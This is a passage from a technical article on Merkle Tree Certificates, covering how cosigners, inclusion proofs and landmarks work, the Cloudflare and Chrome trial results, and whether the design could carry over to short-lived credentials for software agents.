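4. Outside organizations, called cosigners, check that the CA has only added to the log and not changed or removed anything. Some also keep a full copy. They add their own signatures to the new trees.
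5. The CA puts together a certificate from the website's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures, and sends it to the website.
6. Monitors read the log or a cosigner's copy.

When a browser receives the certificate, it uses the inclusion proof to calculate the root of the smaller tree, then checks that the CA and enough cosigners have signed that root. If the CA had left the entry out of the log, the calculated root would not match the signed one, so the browser does not need a separate SCT. Requiring a signature from a cosigner that keeps a full copy of the log also ensures that monitors can get the entry even if the CA's server stops responding.

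Benjamin and colleagues estimate the size of these proofs for a CA as large as Let's Encrypt that issues seven-day certificates and creates a new batch every two seconds. Each batch would contain about 2,500 certificates, and an inclusion proof would need 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. By comparison, a certificate with two SCTs under the present system carries three signatures, which would take up 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44.

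Websites can avoid sending signatures if the browser is up to date. The CA regularly marks the current size of its log as a landmark, for example every hour, and browsers download in the background the hashes of the trees that the landmark covers. A website whose entry is in one of those trees can then send an inclusion proof without signatures. With 4.4 million certificates an hour, the proof needs 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. For seven-day certificates, the browser stores up to 338 hashes per CA, about 11 kilobytes. If the browser has missed an update, the website sends the version with signatures.

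Under this design, seven-day certificates would still create 17 million entries an hour, but each entry would be smaller and would appear in only one log. A monitor could download each entry once and ignore the copies, because the cosigners' signatures show that they are identical. CAs could delete entries after a set period, which removes the need to split logs by date, according to slides on transparency.dev. Each CA would also pay for its own growth, instead of passing the cost on to log operators, who can't control how much it issues.

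In return, the CA takes on a new risk. If it loses part of its log and signs two contradictory versions, it can't continue that log, because cosigners that have signed one version must refuse to sign the other. The CA then has to start a new log, and browser makers should investigate what happened. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because it returns the log to a state before its latest promises. Valsorda gives operators of ordinary logs the same warning.

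### The trial in Chrome

Cloudflare and Chrome's security team have been testing the design on real websites. Luke Valenta of Cloudflare presented the first results, *MTC experiment early results*, at an IETF meeting in March 2026. He reported that the trial covered 1,000 domains that use Cloudflare's network and half of the people running the test version of Chrome. The certificates lasted seven days, and the CA declared a landmark every hour.

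The new certificates cut the median connection time from 116 to 105 milliseconds and the 90th percentile from 380 to 348 milliseconds. At any time, 0.5 to 1.5% of browsers had out-of-date landmarks. Security devices that inspect traffic between the browser and the website caused no problems, probably because current connections encrypt the certificate. The team had to fix some bugs on both sides.

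Valenta expects the advantage to grow when websites adopt quantum-resistant signatures. That seems likely, because the trial compared the design with today's smaller signatures. The measured gain may be a little too high for today's signatures, though, because the largest proofs in the trial were 512 bytes and would reach 700 or 800 bytes on the full web.

The trial used only certificates without signatures, so it had no outside cosigners and no copies of the log, which are the parts that matter most for transparency. Each certificate also had an ordinary one as a fallback, which still went into the existing logs. The results show that browsers can verify inclusion proofs and keep their landmarks up to date, but not how quickly several organizations can sign when a new batch arrives every two seconds, or what happens when one of them is offline. SecurityBrief reports that Google plans two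 more phases, the first with public infrastructure and the second with a separate list of trusted CAs.

### What could carry over to agents

An SVID in certificate form is the easiest case, because it has the same format as a website certificate. The manufacturer's internal issuer could log each SVID, sign every batch and give its agents inclusion proofs. The design by Benjamin and colleagues allows a company to keep such a log private, and lets relying parties accept the issuer's signature alone where nobody requires transparency. That would suit programs inside one company. A supplier who wanted protection against a compromised issuer at the manufacturer would also have to insist on cosigners. *Merkle Tree Certificates Deployment Use Cases* (Gray, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft on where else to use the design, and the IETF working group also lists an October draft on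 using it inside enterprises.

Access tokens need more work because most are signed in a different format, and the draft does not define how to attach an inclusion proof to one. The tree would work for any kind of data. With 8,900 tokens in each two-second batch, a proof would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and the supplier could check it without contacting anyone. The supplier's software would have to support a new format and keep a list of trusted cosigners for every customer, and it would be some time before many suppliers did this.

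The version without signatures looks unsuitable for agents. With hourly landmarks, an entry waits half an hour on average before a landmark covers it, and by then a five-minute token has expired. The issuer could declare a landmark every ten seconds. A supplier would then store only 62 hashes, or 2 kilobytes, but it would have to fetch new ones from every customer's issuer every ten seconds. A supplier willing to contact the issuer that often could download a status list at the same interval and get revocation as well.

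A Merkle Tree Certificate's serial number includes its position in the log, which may help when an intruder takes over the issuer. A relying party can refuse every entry after a given position, even entries it has never seen. If the manufacturer finds that the intruder began signing false SVIDs after entry 50,000, suppliers can reject all later entries and keep accepting the earlier ones. Distrusting the issuer's key would instead cut off every agent at once. With one-hour SVIDs renewed halfway through, the honest agents would have up to an hour to switch to a new issuer. With five-minute credentials the benefit almost disappears, because every honest agent needs a new entry within minutes.

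The trial used seven-day certificates, so a website that renews after 126 hours still has 42 hours to get a new certificate if the log or a cosigner fails. For agents with only 75 seconds left, the issuer would need spare cosigners and a tested way to start a new log almost at once. Nobody has published results for a system that demanding.

Someone also has to run the cosigners. Certificate logs protect nearly everyone who uses the web, but Valsorda describes the list of independent operators as "uncomfortably short". A log of Acme's agents is useful mainly to Acme and the services those agents call, so those companies would probably have to pay for the outside signatures.
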